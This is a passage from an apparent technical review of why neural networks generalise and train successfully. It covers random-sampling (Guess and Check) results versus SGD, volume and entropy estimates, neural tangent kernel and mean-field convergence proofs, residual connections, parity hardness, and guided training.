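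Mingard and colleagues (2021) studied trained networks rather than random ones. They argued that SGD behaves much like a random draw from the weights that fit the training data exactly, so it most often finds the functions that occupy the most volume in weight space. However, their calculations relied on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, which may not hold for practical ones.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues also varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions. They moved random networks towards a "chaotic" regime, in which small changes to the input cause large changes to the output. This weakened the bias, and generalisation got worse. The result is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the bias directly. It also shows that "architecture alone" is slightly misleading, since the distribution of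 the random weights matters too.

A preference for simple functions helps generalisation only if the target function is simple. Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a separate explanation. The network determines the distribution over functions, but whether a set of weights generalises well depends on the labels of the unseen inputs.

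### Counting copies of a small network

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turned this into a generalisation guarantee. They assume that a small network, the teacher, labels every input correctly. Guess and Check samples a student network with the same depth as the teacher but more neurons per layer. Let p be the probability that one random draw of the student's weights computes exactly the teacher's function. The argument has three steps.

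1. A copy of the teacher turns up after 1/p draws on average. Every copy fits the data, so Guess and Check usually stops by then.
2. The draws don't depend on the data, so someone could have written them all down in advance. Guess and Check is therefore choosing from a list of roughly 1/p functions.
3. The counting bound for finite classes applies to this list, with ln(1/p) in place of ln|H|.

The list's actual length is random and depends on the training set, but allowing for this adds only a small term. For an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have more than

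(ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ)) / ε

examples. What remains is to show that p is not too small.

Suppose each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. A student can reproduce the teacher using only a few neurons in each layer. The weights between these neurons must match the teacher's, and their incoming weights from all other neurons must be zero. The other neurons' incoming weights can take any value, because their output never reaches the chosen neurons. Each fixed weight has the right value with probability 1/Q, so p is at least (1/Q)^k, where k is the number of fixed weights.

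For example, a student with 100 inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 40,501 weights, including the constant (the bias) that each neuron adds. If the teacher's hidden layers have five neurons each, the argument fixes 5 × 101 = 505 weights in each hidden layer and 101 at the output, or 2,121 in total. With 8-bit weights, Q = 256, and the bound requires about 168,000 examples to guarantee an error below 7% with 99% probability. The counting bound for the whole class requires about 3.2 million. That is 19 times as many, which matches the ratio of all weights to fixed weights.

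The guarantee only requires that a teacher exists, not that anyone knows it or looks for it, and it automatically improves if a smaller teacher exists. Making the student too large also does fairly little harm. If its hidden layers grow to 1,000 neurons, the total number of weights rises 77-fold to 3.1 million, but the number of fixed weights rises only about eightfold, to 16,521.

A small change to the architecture further reduces the number of weights that must be fixed. Many networks multiply each neuron's summed input by an adjustable scale, for example as part of batch normalisation, a layer that standardises the size of signals. Setting one scale and one bias to zero then switches off a whole neuron, so all the weights leading out of it can take any value. The number of fixed weights falls from 2,121 to 1,382 in the network of width 100, and from 16,521 to 8,582 in the network of width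 1,000. Adding the scales changes how many parameter settings compute each function, while barely changing which functions the network can compute.

The same argument limits the share of bad fits directly, which proves the volume hypothesis under these assumptions. In the example, with 200,000 training examples, the share of interpolating weights with an error above 7% is less than 10⁻¹⁶⁰ for all but a similarly tiny share of training sets.

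The most important assumption is that the teacher is narrow. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small it would have to be for their bound to match the actual error of standard image networks on ImageNet. For ResNet18, with an error of 30%, the teacher could have at most one eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 weights. For ResNet50, with an error of 25%, it could have at most one twentieth as many, or about 159,000 weights. Nobody knows whether a network of that size could label every ImageNet image correctly, and ordinary training might not find it if it existed. Buzaglo and colleagues also cover an imperfect teacher, but the required number of examples then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

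### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The counting argument fails for real-valued weights because the probability of drawing exactly the right value is zero. Buzaglo and colleagues handled continuous weights only for networks with one hidden layer, and they required the training examples to lie some distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. On generic data, they found this distance so small that their result was no better than the one for quantised weights.

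In October 2026, Madhow and Wang removed the restriction to one hidden layer in *Deep lifts*. They study ReLU networks of width W and depth D whose weights lie between −M and M, drawn uniformly from all settings that fit the n training targets to within a tolerance τ. In place of the teacher is a "witness", a smaller network of width w and depth d that stays within τ/2 of the true function on every possible input. The error is the chance that a new prediction is off by more than τ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most about

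w·d·W·D / n

The full network has roughly W²D weights, so this rate replaces one factor of W with w·d, a large reduction if the witness is small. The proof again counts settings that imitate the small network, but each copied weight can now vary within a small interval. Strongly negative biases switch off the surplus neurons. The extra factor d arises because the effects of small weight changes can build up from layer to layer. This factor can be much smaller for witnesses that are insensitive to such changes.

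Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change m of the training targets by a bounded amount. The sampled network has to fit the wrong targets too, and the rate becomes

W·(w·D + m)·d / n

The proof uses a small add-on network that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted example and is zero at the others. Together with the witness, it fits every example. The add-on exists only in the proof, and sampled networks may well memorise errors in some other way. The theorem also requires some spare width, a large enough range for the weights, and inputs that aren't too close together.

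If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error stays at about W times that share instead of falling to zero, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For a network of width 100 with 1% of its labels wrong, this is 100%, so the guarantee is useful only when wrong labels are very rare. Still, it shows that a randomly chosen network can fit a few wrong labels and still generalise.

Another theorem gives an error of exactly zero. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, treat each training example as an equation that the weights must satisfy. In a linear model with two weights, one example leaves a line of possible weights, and a second usually leaves a single point. In general, almost every interpolating network computes the target exactly once the number of examples reaches

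(dimension of the weight space) − (dimension of the set of weights that compute the target) + 1

Adding redundant weights can raise both dimensions equally, and then the larger network needs no more data. The theorem requires noiseless targets that the network can represent exactly. It also requires smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

None of these results describes a practical training method. Madhow and Wang say that their sampler is infeasible to run, and they study it to isolate the part of generalisation that does not depend on the optimiser.

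### Width can erase the bias

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that Guess and Check can get worse as networks get wider, until it is no better than chance. They studied matrix factorisation, in which the network's output is a product of weight matrices. The training data are some measurements of an unknown low-rank matrix, and the task is to recover the rest of it. Their results also cover versions with a nonlinear activation between the matrices.

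A 2×2 example shows why width matters. Suppose the unknown matrix has rank one, so its rows are multiples of each other. Its first row is (1, 2) and its second row starts with 3, so the missing entry must be 6. A two-layer network with one hidden unit computes a column times a row, which always has rank one, so if it fits the three known entries, it also fills in 6.

With k hidden units, the product is a sum of k random matrices of this kind. As k grows, the central limit theorem makes the four entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so the three known entries carry no information about the fourth. Guess and Check still fits the known entries, but its value for the missing one is as random as it would be without the data. Gradient descent does better because, when the weights start small, it tends towards low-rank solutions even in wide networks. Alexander and colleagues describe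 this as the first canonical case in which Guess and Check is provably worse than gradient descent.

Depth has the opposite effect. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many of them makes the differences grow exponentially, until one direction dominates and the product is close to rank one. In deep networks of fixed width, most of the volume therefore corresponds to matrices whose filled-in entry is close to 6. Alexander and colleagues prove that Guess and Check improves with depth, but the bias towards low rank helps only because the target also has low rank.

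These results are consistent with the guarantees above, which require the number of examples to grow in proportion to the student's width. Alexander and colleagues let the width grow while the amount of data stays the same. In the earlier example, 168,000 examples guarantee an error below 7% for width 100, but only below about 54% for width 1,000, which is no use with two classes. The bound gets even weaker at larger widths, so the counting argument doesn't exclude a fall to chance level.

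Depth causes no contradiction either. The counting bound gets looser with depth, but a looser upper limit doesn't mean that the error itself rises.

Yoshida and colleagues' theorem is also compatible, even though its threshold need not grow with width. In the 2×2 example, it requires five random measurements at any width of two or more. The matrix has only four entries, so five measurements already determine it completely.

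For a real network, the answer therefore depends on how its width compares with the amount of data and the size of the smallest adequate teacher. Nobody knows the size of that teacher, so we need experiments to answer the question.

### Experiments with a few dozen examples

Guess and Check is easy to program, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of labels. A random labelling matches 32 binary labels about once in 4.3 billion tries. For 600 labels with ten classes, the chance is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. When the labels follow a simple pattern, random networks match them more often than random labellings do, but not often enough to make the method feasible on large training sets.

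Chiang and colleagues therefore worked with very few examples. They trained networks with several gradient-free methods, including Guess and Check, and obtained test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture and that the bias of SGD is secondary.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in this comparison. They took 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7 from the MNIST dataset and generated 2,000 interpolating networks with each method. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and Guess and Check 82.8%. But weights this large produce large outputs, so once SGD fits the examples, the loss and its gradients are tiny and training nearly stops. With standard starting weights,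 SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network changes the size of the outputs but not which class the network predicts.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted all the training examples, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case, so SGD itself also helps networks generalise.

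Chance accuracy on this task is 50%, random fits reach 83%, and properly trained SGD reaches 96%. Random fits therefore cover about 33 of the 46 percentage points between chance and SGD, so most of what the trained networks achieve here does not require gradient descent. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) credits Mingard and colleagues with a useful distinction between why networks generalise at all and what makes networks that already generalise do better. On this small task, the architecture is enough to explain the accuracy of random fits, but not the further improvement from SGD.

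Das and colleagues confirm in a larger experiment that the starting weights can strongly affect test accuracy. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 using SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128 images. The networks reached at least 99.5% training accuracy whatever the scale of the starting weights, but their test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest scale to 58.6% for the largest. If SGD sampled interpolating networks by volume, the starting scale should not have mattered. With a well-tuned training recipe, the difference disappeared and test accuracy was 94.2%, so how closely SGD resembles random sampling depends partly on the training settings.

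Peleg and Hein then varied the size of their networks, using up to 32 training examples from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD. With Guess and Check, width made little difference to generalisation or to the share of random draws that fitted the data. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which leaves a larger margin between the training examples and the decision boundary in wider networks. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width also helps random networks, but they grouped networks by a loss normalised by the size of the weights, a measure that is hard to compare across widths. When Peleg and Hein instead normalised by how sensitive the output is to the input, they found the opposite trend.

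Extra layers made Guess and Check consistently worse, and SGD either stagnated or also got worse. Since both methods showed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. This doesn't refute the theorem on depth in matrix factorisation, because a bias towards rank one suits a low-rank matrix but may not suit images. Peleg and Hein also expect deeper networks to do better with more data, but Guess and Check can't be used to test this.

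### Measuring volumes with hundreds of examples

For larger training sets, we need a way to estimate the volume of weights that fit the data without relying on random guesses to find them. Physicists have the same problem when they want to know how many arrangements of a material's particles have a given energy, a number whose logarithm they call the entropy. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), Ge Zhang applied the physicists' methods to a small, fully connected network that had to separate the arms of a spiral. Among weights that fitted the training data, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, which rose with the network's depth.

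Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to several tasks and to networks with up to a million weights. They estimated how much volume belongs to each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the most common test performance was generally better than SGD's. The published version (April 2026) adds that the advantage is larger in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough. This fits Alexander and colleagues' theorem, in which width also works against random sampling.

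Typical networks that fit the training data exactly may differ from trained ones even when both generalise perfectly. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares the two on modular arithmetic by making them memorise additional, noisy examples. The typical networks, sampled from high-entropy regions, kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, fell to about 75%. This result concerns robustness, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that training just picks a typical network among those that fit the data.

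Peleg and Hein found that random fits generalised clearly worse than networks trained with SGD, while Yang and colleagues found that they did as well or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, so they tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Each dataset has ten classes. All their networks had one or two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and every weight was either −1 or +1.

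The smallest network has 75,958 weights and so 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ settings. Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many of these have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm takes a random walk through the settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate g of the number of settings with each combination. It accepts a move from a combination with estimate g to one with estimate g′ with probability g/g′, or always if g is larger. The walk therefore tends towards combinations that seem rare. After each step, the algorithm multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a factor greater than one, which makes the walk less likely to return there. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the algorithm reduces the factor and continues. The estimates eventually become proportional to the true numbers. The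 longest run took 645 hours.

The table shows how many percentage points higher test accuracy was with gradient descent than with a typical random fit. Gradient descent here means training on the full dataset with Adam, using a method adapted to binary weights.

| Dataset | Network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
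| MNIST | Wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The gap shrank at every step except between 300 and 600 images for the deeper network on MNIST, where it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points. This rise may be noise, because the trained networks' accuracy varied by four to six points between runs. With more data, the volume of interpolating networks also became concentrated in a narrower range of test accuracy.

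With 30 MNIST images, a typical random fit of the base network reached 28.5% accuracy and gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the accuracies were 75.0% and 88.5%. Chance level is 10%, so random fits achieved 38% of gradient descent's improvement over chance with 30 images and 83% with 600. This supports the view of Pakman and colleagues that the architecture matters more, relative to the update rule, as the amount of data increases.

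The trend in the ratio of the errors is less clear. On MNIST, the base network's random fits made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The gap on MNIST therefore shrank partly because both methods made fewer mistakes as the number of images grew. Gradient descent made fewer mistakes than the random fits in all 18 comparisons, and nothing in the table shows that the gap would close.

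The effect of width again differed between studies. Random fits were slightly more accurate in the wider network in five of six cases, whereas Peleg and Hein found almost no effect. Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference to the particular networks and datasets.

These experiments are also far from ordinary practice. The networks are small, 600 images is 1% of MNIST's training set, and limiting weights to −1 and +1 restricts both random sampling and training. Because the weights can't be zero, the counting argument of Buzaglo and colleagues doesn't directly apply to these networks. The experiments that found random fits equal to or better than SGD used continuous weights, so the amount of data may not be the only reason the results disagree. Testing this would require comparing both kinds of weights on the same networks and tasks, with several training set sizes.

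## Which architectures can be guaranteed to train successfully?

Guess and Check becomes infeasible beyond a few dozen labels, so in practice networks depend on gradient descent to find weights that fit. The loss is not convex, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to succeed in general. Yet Zhang and colleagues trained small image networks to fit their training sets perfectly, even with random labels. In 2018, several groups proved that gradient descent reaches zero training loss if the network is wide enough.

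### Why very wide networks reach zero loss

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) analyses a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units. The network multiplies each unit's output by a fixed sign, +1 or −1, adds up the results and divides by √m. Gradient descent trains only the hidden layer, using the squared error.

Their proof follows the predictions instead of the weights. Let r be the list of residuals (prediction minus target) on the n training examples. If the steps are very small, training changes the residuals at the rate

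r′ = −K·r

K is an n × n matrix. Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on those examples with respect to the trained weights. A large entry means a step that changes the prediction on one example also changes the prediction on the other.

The squared error ‖r‖² falls at the rate 2rᵀKr, which is at least 2λ‖r‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. If K stays constant, the squared error after time t (the number of steps times the learning rate) is at most exp(−2λt) times its initial value, so the error goes to zero for any targets if λ is positive.

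For example, take two inputs of length one at an angle of 60°. With random weights and many units, each entry of K is close to the cosine of the angle between its two inputs, multiplied by the chance that a random unit is active on both. This is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 for an input paired with itself and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for the two different inputs. The eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3, so λ = 1/3 and the squared error falls at least as fast as exp(−2t/3). If the two inputs were identical, all four entries would be 1/2 and λ would be zero, because no network can give one input two different outputs. Du and colleagues prove that λ is positive for the infinitely wide network as long as no two inputs are parallel, which is true of most real datasets.

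In a real network, K changes during training because the gradients depend on the weights. Width limits this change in three steps.

1. Dividing the output by √m also divides each unit's gradient by √m. If the network is 100 times wider, each unit's weights move about a tenth as far.
2. In this network, K depends on the weights only through which units are active on which examples. A small movement changes this only for the few units that started very close to switching on or off.
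3. K therefore stays close to its initial value and the error shrinks exponentially. The gradients shrink with it, so the total movement of the weights stays small.

The same steps give the required width. Let δ be the probability of failure that the guarantee allows. K is stable if no unit's weights move further than about λδ/n², and the weights move at most about n/(λ√(δm)). The movement stays within the limit when m is at least about n⁶/(λ⁴δ³), which is the width in the theorem.

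Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) gave K its usual name in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. The neural tangent kernel is the function that maps any two inputs to the inner product of their gradients. The paper covers fully connected networks of any depth with smooth activation functions, in the limit of infinite width. In this limit, the kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, and it stays constant over any finite training time. The paper also proves that λ is positive for distinct inputs of length one if the network has at least one hidden layer and the activation function is not a polynomial. However, it does not give a sufficient width for a finite network.

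### How much width the proofs require

Two papers soon extended the finite-width result to deep networks. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) assumed smooth activation functions, while *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) treated ReLU networks. The table gives the sufficient width of each hidden layer for n examples and H layers, omitting constants, logarithms and data-dependent factors such as powers of 1/λ. The last row gives Allen-Zhu, Li and Song's result as described by Du and colleagues.

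| Network | Proof | Sufficient width | For n = 1,000 and H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, ReLU | Du and colleagues | n⁶ | 10¹⁸ (with H = 1) |
| Deep, fully connected, smooth | Du and colleagues | n⁴ · 2^O(H) | 10¹² times a factor exponential in H |
| Deep, residual connections, smooth | Du and colleagues | n⁴H² | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Deep, ReLU, with or without residual connections | Allen-Zhu and colleagues | n³⁰H³⁰ | 10¹²⁹ |

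Du and colleagues warn that the two papers can't be compared fairly because they make different assumptions about the data. But even for only 1,000 training examples, every width in the table is far larger than that of any network in use.

These widths are sufficient but not necessary. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) proved a guarantee for deep networks that requires the total number of trainable weights to grow only linearly with the number of examples, and showed that slower growth is not enough, apart from a logarithmic factor. This brings the required size close to that of practical networks. In the paper's experiments, networks with this guarantee generalised well on a natural dataset but not on a random one.

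That outcome was to be expected, because the wide-network theorems hold for any bounded targets, including random ones, and so cannot also guarantee a small error on new data.

### What the kernel regime gives up

If the weights w barely move from their starting values w₀, a straight-line approximation describes the network well throughout training:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

In this regime, called the kernel regime, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the entries of ∇f(x; w₀). The architecture and the random starting weights determine these features before training begins, so they do not adapt to the training data. Jacot and colleagues found that the wider the network, the less each hidden unit's output changes during training. The units' combined change is still enough to fit the data, but no single unit learns to detect anything specific to the task.

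A network can fit the data without learning features. Du and colleagues point out in their paper on networks with one hidden layer that training only the output weights, with the hidden layer frozen at random values, is a convex problem. A wide enough network still reaches zero loss this way, but it learns a different function than it would if the hidden layer were trained. A proof of convergence is therefore not evidence that a network has learned useful features.

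The kernel regime does predict the order in which a network learns. In the two-input example, equal errors on both inputs shrink at rate 2/3 and opposite errors at rate 1/3, so the network learns what the two targets have in common before it learns their difference. Jacot and colleagues suggest this as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slowest patterns, which may be mostly noise.

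### Guarantees that allow features to change

Mean-field theory scales the output differently. When a network with m units divides their sum by √m, each unit's contribution has to change by only about 1/√m to shift the output by 1, if they all change in the same direction. With 10,000 units, this is 0.01. The mean-field version divides by m, so the output is an average, and shifting it by 1 requires each contribution to change by about 1, however many units there are. With a learning rate scaled to match, the units can adapt to the data even in the limit of infinite width.

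In that limit, a density describes how many units have each setting of their weights, and training changes this density. The squared loss is convex in the density, meaning that the loss of a mixture of two densities is never higher than the same mixture of their losses. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains that this doesn't immediately prove convergence, because gradient descent cannot mix densities. It moves each unit along a continuous path and can't make a unit jump from one setting of its weights to another.

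The proofs therefore need further conditions. One proof adds noise to SGD, and training then converges to a unique global minimum of an objective that approximates the squared error as closely as desired. Another covers gradient descent without noise, for networks and losses that respond to rescaled weights in a particular way. Both concern networks with one hidden layer, because a single density of units doesn't describe the connections between several layers. Du, Lee and colleagues add that such results may require exponentially many units.

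According to *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* (2025), most mean-field guarantees cover only networks with two or three layers. The paper's proof covers any number of hidden layers and does not rely on the kernel regime. But it applies to a different training method, block coordinate descent, which updates one group of variables at a time and keeps the rest fixed.

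*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) keeps ordinary gradient descent and covers a much wider range of architectures, including transformers with many layers. The activation functions must be very smooth, which allows GELU, a common choice in transformers, but not ReLU. One layer near the output must have more than N·d units, where N is the number of examples and d is the number of outputs per example, but all the other layers can be narrow. That one layer would need more than 10,000 units for 1,000 examples with ten outputs each, and more than a billion for a million examples with 1,000 outputs each.

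The proof uses the same kind of matrix as K, but this one changes during training. If μ is its smallest eigenvalue at some step, the squared length of the gradient is at least 2μ/N times the loss. As long as μ is positive, the gradient can't be zero while the loss is above zero. Wang proves that μ stays positive at every step for almost every starting point, apart from a few technical exceptions, and that each step reduces the loss by a fraction proportional to μ.

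But μ can get ever closer to zero. If successive steps reduced the loss by 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on of its current value, it would fall at every step without ever dropping below half its initial value. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the gradient becomes small. Wang also proves that the loss is zero wherever the gradient is exactly zero, except in a set of weights with no volume. Training can still approach a point in that set from outside, so this doesn't rule out convergence to a high loss.

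The weights can move a long way, which is an advantage over the kernel regime. The permitted learning rate depends on the depth and on the smaller dimension of each weight matrix, whereas in most kernel-regime proofs it shrinks as the network gets wider. The theorem does not cover SGD or Adam.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) obtain a low loss by adding weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. They assume that the weight settings with zero training loss separate the starting point from the region around zero. As the weights move towards zero, they must then come close to these settings, and for some time the training loss is at most proportional to the square of the learning rate.

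This assumption looks hard to satisfy. In a network with two weights, fitting one number usually leaves a curve of solutions, which can enclose the region around zero, but fitting two numbers usually leaves isolated points, which can't. In general, the solutions can enclose a region only if their dimension is at most one less than that of the space of weights, and each additional number to fit tends to remove another dimension. So there is still no proof that ordinary gradient descent brings practical deep networks to zero loss while they learn features. Proofs for newer update rules such as Muon also mostly show that gradients become small, not that the loss becomes low.

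### Depth, residual connections and normalisation

Many networks that are wide enough to fit their training data still train badly, and a chain of single weights shows one reason. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 20 weights in turn:

f(x) = w₂₀ · w₁₉ · … · w₁ · x

The gradient for any one weight contains the product of the other 19. If every weight is 0.5, this product is 0.5¹⁹, or about two millionths, so gradient descent hardly changes the weights. If every weight is 1.5, the product is about 2,200, so even a modest step may overshoot.

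A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so each layer in the chain computes x + vx, or (1 + v)x. If all the weights v start at zero, every layer starts as the identity and the product of the other 19 factors is exactly 1, as it would be at any depth. The starting values still matter, because with v = 0.5 in every layer, each factor is 1.5 and the product is again about 2,200. Dividing 0.5 by the number of layers gives v = 0.025 and reduces the product to about 1.6. In general, (1 + c/H)ᴴ stays below eᶜ at any depth H.

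Du, Lee and colleagues use this 1/H scaling in their residual networks, which explains the difference in the table of widths. In a network of finite width, K differs slightly from its infinite-width value. Each layer of a plain network can multiply this difference by a constant factor, so their proof needs a width that grows exponentially with depth to keep the difference small. In a residual network, the total factor stays bounded, so a polynomial width is enough. The same proof covers convolutional residual networks, with an extra factor polynomial in the number of image patches.

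However, this comparison doesn't prove that plain networks need exponential width. Du and colleagues say that careful initialisation may avoid the exponential factor with activation functions such as ReLU, and the width that Allen-Zhu and colleagues require is polynomial in depth for plain networks too. Hardt and Ma gave more direct evidence in 2016, when they proved that residual connections prevent vanishing gradients in networks without activation functions, provided the residual weights are not too far from zero.

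Wang proves a more general but weaker property. A layer can destroy information, for instance by mapping (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0). Adding a residual connection makes the output (2x₁, x₂), which preserves both numbers. For any smooth enough layer f, the map x + ηf(x) avoids this kind of collapse at almost every input, for all but finitely many values of η. A stack of such layers also avoids it. But avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that training succeeds. The chain of 0.5s also preserves its input, which can be recovered by dividing the output by 0.5²⁰, but its gradients are still tiny.

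Normalisation layers control the size of signals in another way. If a layer halves the length of every vector, normalising its output restores the length, so the halvings can't accumulate over 20 layers. If normalisation makes the output independent of the size of a layer's weights, doubling those weights halves their gradient, which changes how far a given learning rate moves them relative to their size. Wang's theorem applies to networks with batch or layer normalisation, but it doesn't show that either improves convergence.

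### A function that gradient descent cannot find

Gradients can also be tiny because of the task. Suppose each input consists of 1,024 random numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the numbers at ten fixed positions. This function is called a parity because the label depends on whether the number of −1s at those positions is even or odd. A small fully connected network can compute it, and little data is needed to identify it. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten positions, so by the counting bound, about 840 examples guarantee with 99% confidence that any ten-position parity that fits them all has an error of at most 7%. Its error must then be zero, because any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs.

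Gradient descent can't exploit this. Suppose the loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − label × output), and all outputs are between −1 and 1. The gradient for any weight is then minus the average of label × g(x), where g(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. The function g doesn't depend on which ten positions determine the label, so the gradient depends on them only through the correlation between g and the parity.

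Any two different parities have zero correlation, because their product is also a parity and is +1 as often as −1. They therefore act like perpendicular axes, so by Pythagoras's theorem in many dimensions, the squared correlations of g with all of them add up to at most the average of g², which is at most 1 here. Averaged over 3 × 10²³ parities, the squared gradient is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴, which makes a typical gradient about 2 × 10⁻¹². Distinguishing it from chance would take on the order of 10²³ examples. Adam would take larger steps, but with fewer examples it would mainly amplify the random fluctuations.

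*Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) uses this argument to compare the two architectures on tasks whose labels depend on k neighbouring positions out of n, where k is about log n. Shuffling the input positions makes no difference to a fully connected network on average, so a parity of neighbouring positions is as hard for it as a parity of scattered ones. Its average squared gradient at the start of training is tiny unless the network's size grows faster than any polynomial in n.

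A convolutional network with one hidden layer can solve the task. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz start each filter with random signs and choose its bias so that the filter responds only when a patch matches those signs exactly. Ten positions have 1,024 possible sign patterns, and with about 94,500 random filters, there is a 99% probability that every pattern has matching filters. The output layer then only has to learn which patterns at which location should count as +1, and this is a convex problem.

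Gradient descent on both layers provably succeeds with numbers of filters and steps that are polynomial in n, although both grow roughly as n³. The filters barely move during training, so the convolutional network succeeds by using features its architecture already supplies rather than by learning them. The proof also works if each location has its own filters, so the advantage comes from locality rather than weight sharing.

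In experiments, networks with one hidden layer were given a row of handwritten digits and had to predict the parity of the middle three. Convolutional and locally connected networks did well at every length tested, while the fully connected network did no better than chance with 19 digits. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits, the fully connected network did best on short rows, and all three did poorly on long ones.

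The fully connected half of the theorem covers only the gradient at the start of training, not later steps, although gradient descent will hardly move from its starting point. This half of the theorem doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture about which problems are hard to compute, so the new algorithms and proofs of 2026 don't affect it. The difficulty is specific to learning from gradients, because a fast method for learning parities without noise has long existed. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more than 1,024 examples usually determine all the unknowns.

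If nobody knows the order of the inputs, an automated search for a better architecture would have to find k relevant positions among n. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz note in a side remark that no polynomial-time algorithm for this was known in 2020. A 1994 theorem rules out a polynomial-time solution for methods that learn only from estimated averages over the data.

### Guiding a network that trains badly

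A wide enough fully connected network can represent everything a convolutional one can, so its failures on images might come from its initial weights and the path training takes from them. In *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing the path while keeping the architecture fixed. They trained a "target" network on its usual task, with an added loss term that penalises differences from a "guide" network, which has a more suitable architecture and fixed weights.

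The method compares a layer of the guide network with a layer of the target network by passing the same batch of 256 examples through both networks. For each layer, it computes how similar the layer's responses are for every pair of examples, which gives a 256 × 256 matrix. The extra loss is small if the two matrices have the same pattern. The layers can have different sizes, and the target doesn't have to copy the guide's outputs.

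The guide can be a trained network or one with random weights. A random guide has learned nothing about the task, so any benefit must come from its architecture. The table shows accuracy for each target. On ImageNet, a prediction counts as correct if the right category is among the network's top five, so random guessing would score 0.5%. Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state.

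| Target and task | Guide | No guide | Trained guide | Random guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 50 layers, ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| Fully connected, 3 wide layers, ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 34.1% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| Convolutional, no residual connections, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 70.0% | 78.9% | 68.2% |
| Recurrent, copying a sequence | Transformer | 14.4% | 23.3% | 42.6% |
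| Transformer, parity of a bit string | Recurrent | 72.0% | 78.5% | 70.4% |

On copying, imitating the internal patterns of the random guide tripled the recurrent network's accuracy, even though the guide was an untrained transformer with an accuracy of only about 1%. In the third and fifth rows, only a trained guide helped, so what the guide had learned must have mattered there. Removing residual connections from a ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy from 93.0% to 70.0%, and the trained guide recovered about 9 of the 23 points.

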